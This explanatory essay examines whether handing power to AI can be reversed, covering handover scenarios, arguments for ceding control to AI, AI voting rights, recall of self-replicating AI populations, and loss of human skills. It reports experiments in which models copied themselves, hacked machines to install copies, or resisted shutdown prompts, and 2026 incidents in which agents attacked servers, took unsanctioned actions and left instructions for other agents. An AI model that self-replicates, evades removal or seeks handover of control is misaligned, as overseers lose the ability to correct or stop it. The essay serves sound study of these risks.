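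Waiting may still be better than installing the guardian at once. If ten years of research reduced the chance of a disastrous flaw to 5 percent, the total risk would be about 14 percent, including the risk of a takeover in the meantime. If the takeover risk were 3 percent a year, it would reach 26 percent over those ten years, and installing the guardian now would be better.

The calculation also treats a dictator and a flawed guardian as equally permanent, though people have outlived or overthrown many dictators. Alexander answers that people couldn't bring down a dictator who had AI workers and soldiers. That is plausible for a government that fully controlled such systems, but much less so for one that still depended on human engineers or foreign suppliers.

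Designers could reduce the danger by limiting what the guardian can do. If they went wrong, AI soldiers that could only refuse unlawful orders would be less dangerous than soldiers that could arrest a parliament. People might live with mistaken refusals for years while training a replacement force. But soldiers that could only refuse orders wouldn't stop a coup by someone who had other soldiers.

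### A handover in 2040

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, sets out a timetable for handing control to AI. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Researchers turn alignment into a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and humanity hands over control of the world in 2040. In this sequence, justified trust in the systems is the main condition for the handover.

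The delay would be much easier to reverse than the handover. Either government could abandon the delay and start building again. After a handover of the whole world, no country would have a human-run army or civil service that could help the others recover theirs, so any way back would have to exist inside the new system.

The main objection to the plan is that it moves too fast. Even if experts were confident in 2038 that they had solved alignment, most people couldn't understand the evidence and consent within two years. A coordinated handover also seems to need international regulators, so the citizens of each country wouldn't decide how much authority AI should have there. And because the scenario is both optimistic and meant to be achievable, readers can't easily tell whether a handover in 2040 is the best outcome or only the best that seemed feasible. If it is the latter, setting a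 date could make slower plans look unrealistic.

Rival governments may not keep such an agreement for much longer than ten years, as a defender could argue, but that limit on what is feasible doesn't supply the missing consent. A staggered handover would be easier to reverse. If some countries waited twenty years, their citizens could watch what happened elsewhere and would still have their own officials and soldiers. Those countries would also risk falling behind economically, just as a country that refused to automate its firms would.

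### Should people want to keep control?

Some people think humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI even if nothing forces it to. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to make decisions that people couldn't make in time. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the systems should do moral philosophy and change their values when they find good reasons to, since fixing today's human values in place would probably preserve serious errors.

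In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if a future that follows the correct moral theory is worth 100, one built on a compromise among reasonable theories is worth less than 10. A future without any such direction, which Bentham's Bulldog expects under continued human control, would be worth less than 1. On those figures, even a handoff to AI with a 2 percent chance of the best future and a 98 percent chance of a worthless one would be better than human control.

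Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend that gamble, but it shows how much the argument depends on these guesses. The comparison also leaves out option value, since people who keep control now can still hand off later. Bentham's Bulldog answers that preventing handoff in the short term makes it less likely ever to happen. That might be a reason to write a review date into a moratorium, but it doesn't show that anyone should hand over power early.

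Bentham's Bulldog says that before a handoff, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming, and the systems should be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences and be vastly more intelligent than people. The systems should first make good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, and then advise on the most important decisions for a period before making those decisions themselves. But a company's owners can dismiss an AI system that runs it, and courts can punish the company, so the system's good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could remove it.

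The systems should also be willing to change their values, so that a handoff doesn't lock in their first opinions. This protects against permanent error, but unlike a right of dismissal, it relies on the AI to correct itself, and people can't correct it unless it agrees. Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them, but those voters can choose new representatives at the next election.

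Teslo objects that even a successful handover would end self-government. People would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She says a man building AI at one of the big labs told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety outside the labs hold some version of handoverism. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, but her objection about self-government would apply even if someone could.

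Bentham's Bulldog replies that on several plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, and also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of nearby resources while AI systems direct distant parts of space. This would preserve some self-government, but only as long as the stronger party kept to the agreement. Alexander's comparison of government with a service supports handover less than it seems to, because a city can dismiss its rubbish collectors and hire others. Zhou adds that people's wills conflict and that a permanent settlement would create permanent losers, whereas losers in a democracy can at least try again.

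People also disagree about who should decide on a handover. In late November 2026, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Obsolete replied that any such process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all. By the same reasoning, people who vote on how an AI government should behave haven't thereby consented to having one.

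### Votes and property for AI systems

Authority could also pass to AI systems without anyone handing over a government. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one of the more promising routes is to give economic and political rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems whose welfare matters morally. Digital minds could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions.

A legislature could grant AI systems some rights without others. Companies, for example, are legal persons, meaning that the law allows them to hold rights and duties, and they can own property and sign contracts but can't vote. If AI systems could make contracts, a legislature could withdraw that right and let existing contracts run out. Withdrawing property rights would mean confiscating the AI systems' wealth or paying for it, and they could meanwhile spend that wealth on lobbying. The right to vote would be the hardest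 to withdraw, because AI systems that held it would help decide whether they kept it.

Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives the vote to 1 million AI systems, and their number doubles every year. Later, 60 percent of the humans want to repeal the law, while the other humans and all the AI systems want to keep it. After three years, repeal passes by 30 million votes to 28 million. After four, it fails by 30 million to 36 million. After six years there are 64 million AI voters, so repeal would fail even if every human supported it. A cap on the number of AI voters would prevent this, but it would deny the vote to some systems that were no different from those that had it.

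There are also moral reasons not to take rights back. If digital minds have interests, stripping them of the vote would wrong them, as it would wrong a group of people. Someone who had opposed giving them the vote could consistently oppose taking it away. Repeal might therefore be technically easy but morally unacceptable. The formal test of probability, time and cost would not account for this unless the drafters ruled out unjust ways of going back.

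But withholding rights can be wrong too. Bentham's Bulldog argues that digital minds may well be seriously disenfranchised if nobody changes course, and that far more of them than humans could be affected. The people who exclude them might never be able to make up for it. Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests, but legislators could protect them from cruelty without giving them votes, as they do with animals. This would transfer much less power than voting rights would, although a rule against switching systems off could make a dangerous system harder to remove.

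Some legislatures have already acted on legal personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly to settle who should pay for the damage they cause, but in 2020 it declared that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, and Utah passed one in 2024 that bars its public bodies from granting or recognising it. A later legislature can repeal either state law by an ordinary majority, so these bans are far easier to reverse than a grant of votes to AI would be. The bans don't stop an AI system from making all the decisions for a company, which is already a legal person and can own property.

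## Can a self-replicating AI system be recalled?

Repealing a law does not remove copies of an AI system that run on machines outside the legislature's reach. To withdraw a self-replicating system, people have to remove the copies faster than new ones appear.

### Copying against removal

Suppose each copy makes $b$ new copies a day on average, and people remove copies at a rate of $d$ a day per copy. If there are $N_0$ copies at the start, the number after $t$ days is about

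$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-d)t}$$

The number falls only while $d$ is greater than $b$, so a recall works only while removal is faster than copying.

Suppose the population doubles every three days if nobody interferes, and a police operation removes 95 percent of the copies in one day and then stops. The remaining 5 percent needs a little over four doublings to grow twentyfold, so the population recovers in about 13 days. Recovery would take about 20 days if the operation removed 99 percent of the copies, and about 30 days if it removed 99.9 percent. Leaving a tenth as many copies therefore delays recovery by only about ten days.

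Repeated operations can succeed if they come quickly enough. If the police remove 95 percent of the copies every ten days, the population halves from one operation to the next, and 10,000 copies are gone after about 14 operations. If they do so every 15 days, the population grows by 60 percent between operations.

These figures assume that every copy is equally easy to find. If 200 of the 10,000 copies run on machines that no inspector can reach, the police can repeatedly remove all the others without ever eliminating the system, because the hidden copies keep replacing them. The model also leaves out the limited number of suitable machines, which would eventually stop the growth.

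A recall is much easier at the beginning, while there are few copies. If each copy is twice as likely to make another copy as to be found first, a single escaped copy and all its descendants die out half the time. With ten escaped copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 1 in 1,024.

### Have AI systems copied themselves?

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two freely available language models could already replicate themselves. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself on that computer. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end and nobody had helped. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. In one of the failures, the system shut down the program that ran its own model.

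Critics replied that the systems had mostly copied files already on the machine and started a program, and that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The systems didn't have to find another machine, get into it or pay for it. The group's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends its approach by arguing that other evaluators had tested only separate parts of the task. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that in later tests by Pan's group, 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

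The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on the separate skills that self-replication requires. Its RepliBench (2025) has 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that the model needs to run), installing the model on a new machine and keeping it running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted.

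The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that using several such abilities together, over a long time and in the real world, was beyond the systems of the time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the results of RepliBench and the follow-up by Pan's group conflicted. Neither study had shown a system that kept copying itself while having to acquire resources and avoid detection. However, the review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

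*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a language model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. These models installed a freely available model rather than themselves, because outside users can't access their weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one graphics processor, installed a copy of itself in 33 percent of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

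The experiment left out most of what would make a recall easy. The researchers built the target machines with the necessary processors, a single weakness and no defences, and told the models where to find them. No defenders were looking for the copies. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, poorly defended machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer to testing removal, because in one of its experimental settings an automated process periodically shuts down services to free up computing power.

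Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes a model takes to copy itself with the median of ten days companies take to detect an intrusion. A copy that makes one attempt an hour and survives for ten days makes 240 attempts, so the population grows if more than about 0.4 percent of attempts succeed. The laboratory success rates are far higher, but they come from undefended machines whose addresses the models already knew. Nobody has measured the rate against real machines that a model has to find for itself, and whether a recall would work depends heavily on that rate. If it is one in a thousand, the population would shrink even without better detection.

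In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether models could spread without data centres. According to UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026), the researchers ran one model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. In a simplified test, another model completed the whole cycle of spreading between machines. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The AI That Refuses to Die* adds that the boxes produced less than one word a second, and that in the spreading test a larger model did the copying and installed a smaller one. So the study didn't show a small model spreading by itself, although Anthropic predicts that small models could do so by the end of 2026.

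Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Self-copying programs are old, but an ordinary one may stop when it reaches an unfamiliar machine, while a language model may work out how to run there.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved many AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In July, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. Instead, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and 688 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a Hungarian reconstruction based mainly on an independent investigation, reports that OpenAI's security system had raised an alert on 27 June about unusual activity. The engineers on duty didn't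 stop the runs.

OpenAI started these agents itself, so the incident wasn't self-replication, but it is still evidence about removal. The agents ran on the company's own systems, where it could have stopped them, yet $d$ in the population model was zero until somebody recognised what was happening and decided to act.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, takes a darker view of the same events. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published, he argues that the agents followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, differing mainly in that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He also thinks that shutting such systems down would be harder than it sounds. If he is right, a recall plan has to allow for copies that might act to lower $d$.

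On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity had begun on 25 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, and one agent had left public messages with instructions for other agents. Some later agents found and followed them. Stopping the first agent would not have removed those messages.

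In both cases the operator still controlled the computers its agents ran on. If a population of agents were running on other people's machines, no operator could shut it down within an hour.

### Weights that anyone may keep

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download copies that the developer can't take back. Suppose 1,000 people have the files and each independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting them on request. The chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 23,000. Keeping the files requires no income and very little electricity, and copying them can fix any wear. If reversing the release means returning to a world in which nobody has the model, it is irreversible on any realistic timescale.

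AISI notes that the developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies of a released model that it doesn't host, and that people with the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off other safeguards.

People can recover some of their safety by improving their defences until the model is no longer dangerous. That could take months for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, since defenders can use it to find and fix the same flaws. It would take much longer for a model that helped people make a weapon with no existing defence.

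A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but waiting achieves less if others publish an equally capable model in the meantime. AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. One developer that withholds its weights for a year may therefore gain only a few months for everyone else, while outside researchers lose the chance to study the model directly. A rule that covered all developers would gain more time.

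Released weights also make it harder to recall a running population. In some of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the system downloaded the weights from Hugging Face rather than copying them from its own machine. Even if the police removed every running copy of such a model, anyone with the file could run it again.

### Copies that have to earn or take what they need

AI copies need processors and electricity to run, so a population that can't get them will shrink even without a police operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines self-sovereign agents as AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and describes them as a near-term possibility.

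The platform iLands already makes its agents pay for their computing power. According to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, a Swedish news report, 173 agents had gone dormant by September 2026 because they had run out of money. One agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. According to its log in late September, it had enough money for five more days and had earned nothing.

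Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at one to two dollars an hour. At that price, selling one $75 article would keep a copy running for one and a half to three days. A population of copies that depended on such sales would be easy to recall, because payment and cloud companies could freeze or close its accounts. But an agent with a steady income has human customers, who may object if someone tries to turn it off.

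A population of AI systems that takes over other people's computers doesn't depend on customers or bank accounts. The best evidence about removing one comes from Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself). It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines, although a month earlier Microsoft had released a free update that closed the main hole it used. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses from which the worm would have received orders. Six years later, a study by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines still carried it, even though its makers had abandoned it. The study found no visible effect from centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers.

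Opponents of the Conficker worm contained it but did not eradicate it. The remaining copies harmed almost nobody, which may be why the owners of infected computers didn't remove them. Containment worked because the copies depended on commands from addresses that outsiders could seize. The copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues carried their own weights and instructions, so they could continue without outside commands.

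In another respect Conficker was harder to find than an AI system would be. It used so little computing power that people didn't notice it, while a language model moves large files and keeps expensive processors busy. Unusual data transfers alerted AISI in July. This advantage for defenders will diminish if useful models become small enough to run on household devices, which their owners rarely monitor.

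Recalling a running population of self-replicating AI systems could take anywhere from an hour to many years, depending on who controls the machines, how well people can detect the copies, and whether the weights are public.

### Probes to other stars

Suppose a government launches a probe at a tenth of the speed of light toward Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, about 4.2 light-years away. The probe arrives after 42 years and builds copies of itself from local material, and the copies leave for other stars. If the government changes its mind a day after the launch and sends a second craft at the same speed to stop the first, the second craft will arrive a day late, when the copying may already have begun.

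A faster craft could catch it. If the probe travels at speed $v$ to a star at distance $L$, a craft with the higher speed $w$ has to leave within

$$D = L\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{w}\right)$$

of the first launch to arrive before the probe does. With $L$ in light-years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light, a craft at a fifth of the speed of light would have to leave within 21 years. For a star 100 light-years away, it would have 500 years. The step is then reversible if people expect to build the faster craft before the deadline, but that is a prediction about technology that does not exist when they launch.

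Recall becomes much harder after the first probe arrives and begins copying itself. If every probe sends out two copies, the tenth generation has more than 1,000 probes, all travelling in different directions. To catch them, people would probably need pursuers that could also copy themselves, and would then face the same problem of recalling the pursuers.

A radio signal can overtake any probe. If the government sends a recall order ten years after launch, when the probe is one light-year away, the order arrives a little over a year later. It works only if the probe is listening, accepts the order as genuine and is still built to obey it. Every generation of copies would also have to keep the recall feature, because a single line that lost it would go on spreading while the others stopped. The builders can test the feature before launch, but only for much less time than it would have to last.

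### Traceable copies and permission that expires

Some researchers want to make copying visible or conditional from the start. If each copy had an identity that recorded which system had made it, cloud companies could refuse to run unregistered copies, and investigators who found one could look for related copies. This would raise $d$, but only on machines whose operators checked identities, so it would be of little use on a stolen computer or one whose owner was glad to host a copy.

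*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) covers what should happen to an agent's authority when someone replaces it, splits it into copies or returns it to an earlier version. Suppose an agent may spend €1,000 a day and makes nine copies. If each copy inherits the full permission, the group may spend €10,000 a day. If all ten must share the original allowance, the total stays at €1,000, and a bank can enforce that limit without knowing where the agents run.

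Renewable permission would make every copy stop unless it regularly received a new permit, much as biologists have engineered microbes to die without a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies. People could then recall the system by no longer issuing permits and waiting, without having to find the copies. If a permit lasted a day and new copies inherited whatever time was left on it, a population that doubled every three days could grow by at most 26 percent after the last permits were issued. If a permit lasted 30 days, the population could grow about a thousandfold before it stopped.

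Withholding a permit would stop only the copies that still check for one. Anyone with the weights could remove a check written in software, just as people remove trained refusals, and a capable system might be able to remove it from its own copies. A check built into the processors would be harder to remove, but the processors that people already own don't have one. Governments would have to replace those processors or wait for them to wear out.

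Whoever issued the permits would also have great power. A hospital that depended on the system would have to close wards if the issuer had an outage, and a government that controlled the issuer could threaten to switch off another country's systems. Having several issuers would make an outage or a threat less serious, but all of them would then have to agree to a recall, because a copy could keep running on a permit from any one of them.

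Permits for probes would have to travel from Earth to each probe. A copy at Proxima Centauri would keep working for more than four years after people on Earth stopped sending permits, and a copy a thousand light-years away would keep working for a thousand years.

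## How do societies lose practical knowledge and infrastructure, and can they recover them?

Switching off an AI system returns control to people only if they can do the work the system did. They need equipment that people can operate and the skill to operate it. Skill is harder to store than equipment because much of it isn't written down.

### Knowing more than anyone can write down

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and the slower the bicycle is moving, the more sharply it has to turn. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge, and people pass it on by practising together.

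In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi concluded that an art is lost, usually for good, if a whole generation neglects it. He pointed to laboratories that had tried and failed to reproduce Stradivari's violins. But in later blind tests, professional soloists mostly preferred new violins to old Italian ones. Makers may have lost Stradivari's method but found a good substitute.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none succeeded from written sources alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. Collins later watched a physicist struggle to build another and find that certain wires had to be short. Earlier builders had kept theirs short without knowing that it mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it in an article.

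### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it. In a version of the argument in his book *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

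The physicists who built the first atomic bomb badly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had expected to buy a gun from the military that could fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was suitable, so they had to design one.

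Copying the atomic bomb was also hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But both countries also had to produce the plutonium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken.

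Although Iraq could buy furnaces, high-speed cameras and relevant software, its nuclear weapons programme, which began in the mid-1970s, still had no finished design in 1991. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 caused part of the delay, but MacKenzie also blames a lack of skilled people.

He gives three reasons not to exaggerate the effect of lost skill. People now know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage them to keep trying. They could learn related skills in nuclear power stations or from makers of conventional explosives. A crude bomb might also need much less skill than the weapons governments have chosen to build.

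People taking work back from AI could also use skills from related trades. A country that had automated its tax office could recruit accountants to restart it, unless it had automated accounting as well. Losing one skill is therefore easier to reverse than losing a group of related skills.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse, so advocates of disarmament would welcome it. Legislators who wanted to keep AI delegation reversible would have to prevent such erosion.

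### Relearning Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, closed the factory in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

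The NNSA knew that remaking Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks. It considered a substitute material that would have been easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of another warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The new factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. Production succeeded from the spring of 2008, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead that September, a year behind schedule and about fifteen years after the old factory closed.

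According to the forum essay *how humanity forgot more than it ever knew*, the early batches failed because modern purification removed an impurity that the original Fogbank had needed in order to work. Nobody had recorded which impurity it was or why it mattered. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which links to the Los Alamos laboratory's own account, also attributes the problem to the impurity. Bringing back the retired staff might not have solved it, because they may never have known about the impurity. Like the short wires in the lasers, it was part of how people did the work, but they did not understand its role.

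The essay puts the cost of recovery at more than $69 million. According to the GAO, the largest share, $24 million, went to keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. The NNSA spent another $22 million fixing Fogbank production and $23 million developing the substitute after all. These figures exclude the cost of building the new factory.

The NNSA denies that it ever lost the knowledge. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says that any new production line for such a complex material would have had similar difficulties, and that retirements made them worse. The Center thinks the agency's own conduct mattered at least as much as the lack of trained workers. The GAO's findings give this some support, since the NNSA had moved money away from the pilot plant, where its engineers could have practised.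 Fogbank is therefore poor evidence of how long a well-run recovery would take, but better evidence that an organisation can overestimate its ability to restart production it has stopped.

Good records help societies recover practical knowledge. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for American warheads from 1952 to 1989, and *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of its reports, notebooks and welding procedures. Los Alamos National Laboratory is indexing these records and reports that they are already saving money. But the archive could not replace the plant. After 1989, the United States made no new cores for its stockpile until 2007, and by 2011 Los Alamos had made only about thirty, whereas Rocky Flats had made thousands.

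### How fast do producers forget?

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories that kept working. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They treated experience as a stock that grows with production and shrinks with time:

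$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + q_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the stock of experience in month $t$, $q_t$ is the number of ships built that month, and $\lambda$ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The estimate of $\lambda$ was around 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have only 3 percent of its experience left after a year.

Peter Thompson reexamined the Liberty ships in 2007 with better data and estimated that the yards lost only about 4 to 6 percent of their experience a month, which leaves roughly half after a year. Lanier Benkard had found a similar rate in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner. Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each plane rose again. Benkard estimated that the company kept about 61 percent of its experience each year.

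Suppose doubling a yard's experience cuts the labour needed for each ship by 20 percent. These estimates then imply that a yard losing 5 percent of its experience a month would need about 1.2 times as much labour per ship after a year, while one losing 25 percent a month would need about three times as much. Even the second yard could still build ships. All three studies measured how much efficiency producers lose, and none covered a gap long enough for everyone who knew the work to leave.

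British submarine building came closer to that. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness began its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and its next nuclear submarine, HMS Astute, in 2001. Over roughly the same period, it shed most of its workforce. By 2009, according to Britain's National Audit Office, the first three Astute boats were £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget and the programme was 57 months late. *Learning from Experience* (2011), by John Schank and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the trouble to the gap. It also cites other causes, such as the defence ministry's loss of its own submarine experts and difficulties with new design software, so the yard's lost skills don't explain the whole overrun.

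Britain's recovery depended on help from the American submarine builder Electric Boat, which sent experienced designers and managers from 2003. These people were available because the United States had kept building submarines through the 1990s, partly to preserve its yards' skills. If every submarine-building country had stopped in 1993, Britain would have had no active builder to ask for help. Similarly, Klarna could rehire customer service agents because other companies still employed them.

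### Did Tasmania lose its skills?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants used a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders did. They didn't make bone tools or eat scaled fish, although their ancestors had done both. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

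In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or insight. The larger the number of learners $N$, the better the best copy is likely to be. The average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how far a typical copy falls short and $\beta$ how much copies vary. Skill grows only if $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, 84 learners are enough. If it is eight times $\beta$, the craft needs about 1,700, and if it is nine times, about 4,500. So an isolated population of 4,000 could keep improving at the easier crafts while gradually losing the hardest one.

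Krist Vaesen and colleagues dispute both the model and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner, and that surveys of such societies don't consistently find simpler tools in smaller populations. The losses in Tasmania may also have other explanations. The climate warmed after the ice age, so people may have had less need for the fitted clothes they probably made with bone tools. They may have given up fish because seals and other food were richer. Archaeologists can date the last bone tools, but they can't tell whether people forgot how to make them or stopped wanting them.

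Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose skills. The model is still a reason to worry about small groups of experts kept in reserve. If a firm keeps four clerks to train others in an emergency, all four jobs might stay filled while the clerks' skills decline, because each newcomer would have so few people to learn from.

### When the last teachers leave

Suppose a craft has 4,000 practitioners who each work for 40 years, with 100 entering and 100 retiring each year. If nobody enters for 30 years, 1,000 practitioners will remain, and all of them will retire within the next ten years. Suppose also that training takes five years and that each practitioner can teach four people at a time. Only practitioners with at least five years left before retirement can finish teaching a course.

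| Years without entrants | Practitioners left | Able to teach a full course | Years to rebuild the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 34 | 600 | 100 | 15 |
| 36 | 400 | none | has to relearn the craft first |

A gap of up to 20 years doesn't lengthen recovery. After 34 years the recovery time has tripled, and after 36 years ordinary training can't restore the craft at all, although 400 people still practise it. The deadline for recovery therefore comes one training period before the last practitioner retires. An official who counted practitioners would see a steady decline of 100 a year and no sign of a sudden change.

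The cost also jumps at the deadline. If training costs €50,000 a person, rebuilding the whole workforce costs €200 million at any time before then. Afterwards, the craft has to be worked out again first. If that takes 100 researchers ten years and costs €500 million, the total rises to €700 million and recovery takes 25 years instead of 15. The government could delay the jump by paying people to work past retirement, but only for as long as they were able to teach.

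### Working a power grid by hand

People can use their skills to run infrastructure only if they can control the equipment. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway describe how the distributors switched to manual operation and sent crews to the substations to close the breakers. Power was back within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so the distributors had to run parts of the network by hand long after power returned.

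This worked because the breakers still had manual controls, and crews knew where to go and what to do. A distributor that had cut either to save money would have taken much longer to restore power. The attack also did not affect the power stations or the national transmission grid, so the crews had a working system to reconnect to.

A manual fallback also needs enough staff. One of the distributors lost about 30 substations. Ten crews that can each restore one substation an hour would need three hours to restore 30, but twelve and a half days to restore 3,000, working around the clock. Staffing that is adequate for a local failure could be far too low if a government had to switch off one AI system that ran the whole national grid.

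### Keeping a skill alive on purpose

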